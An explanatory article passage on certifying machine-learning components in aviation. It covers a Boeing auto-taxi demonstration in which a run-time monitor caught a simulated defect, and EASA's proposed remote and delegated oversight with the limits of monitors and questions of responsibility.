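Collins Aerospace and its partners gave a learned component in Boeing's automatic taxiing system a simulated defect, and a monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The test shows that the switching works when the monitor detects a problem. Like other demonstrations with deliberate faults, it doesn't measure how often the monitor would detect naturally occurring mistakes, such as those a camera makes on a wet evening.

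### An oversight system in place of a person

Most arrangements flown so far have a human who can take over as the final backup. According to mefby, EASA's proposed Issue 03 describes two kinds of supervision for operations where that person is remote or absent. Under remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" is designed to emulate a human supervisor. Both are meant to satisfy the EU AI Act's requirement for effective human oversight.

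The simplest operational oversight system would be a run-time monitor with a backup, and all the points about recoverable states and common causes would apply to it. Emulating a watchful human is a much larger task. A safety pilot may notice smoke, a strange noise or a vehicle on the runway, even though nobody listed these as things to check. A rule-based monitor covers only the hazards its designers wrote down. A learned overseer might recognise more hazards, but the applicant would then have to justify a second learned component at least as strictly as the first and show that the two don't make the same mistakes.

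Independence also matters more here than under human supervision. A remote pilot who relies on the system's alerts won't intervene if the system doesn't detect its own error, and a monitor that uses the same camera as the system can miss the same error.

Delegated oversight is still far from being a rule. EASA's formal proposal of November 2025 only goes up to AI Level 2. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA says authorities should ask applicants, among other things, who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation. A monitor can take over detecting failures, but it can't be held responsible for them, so the manufacturer or operator would have to be.
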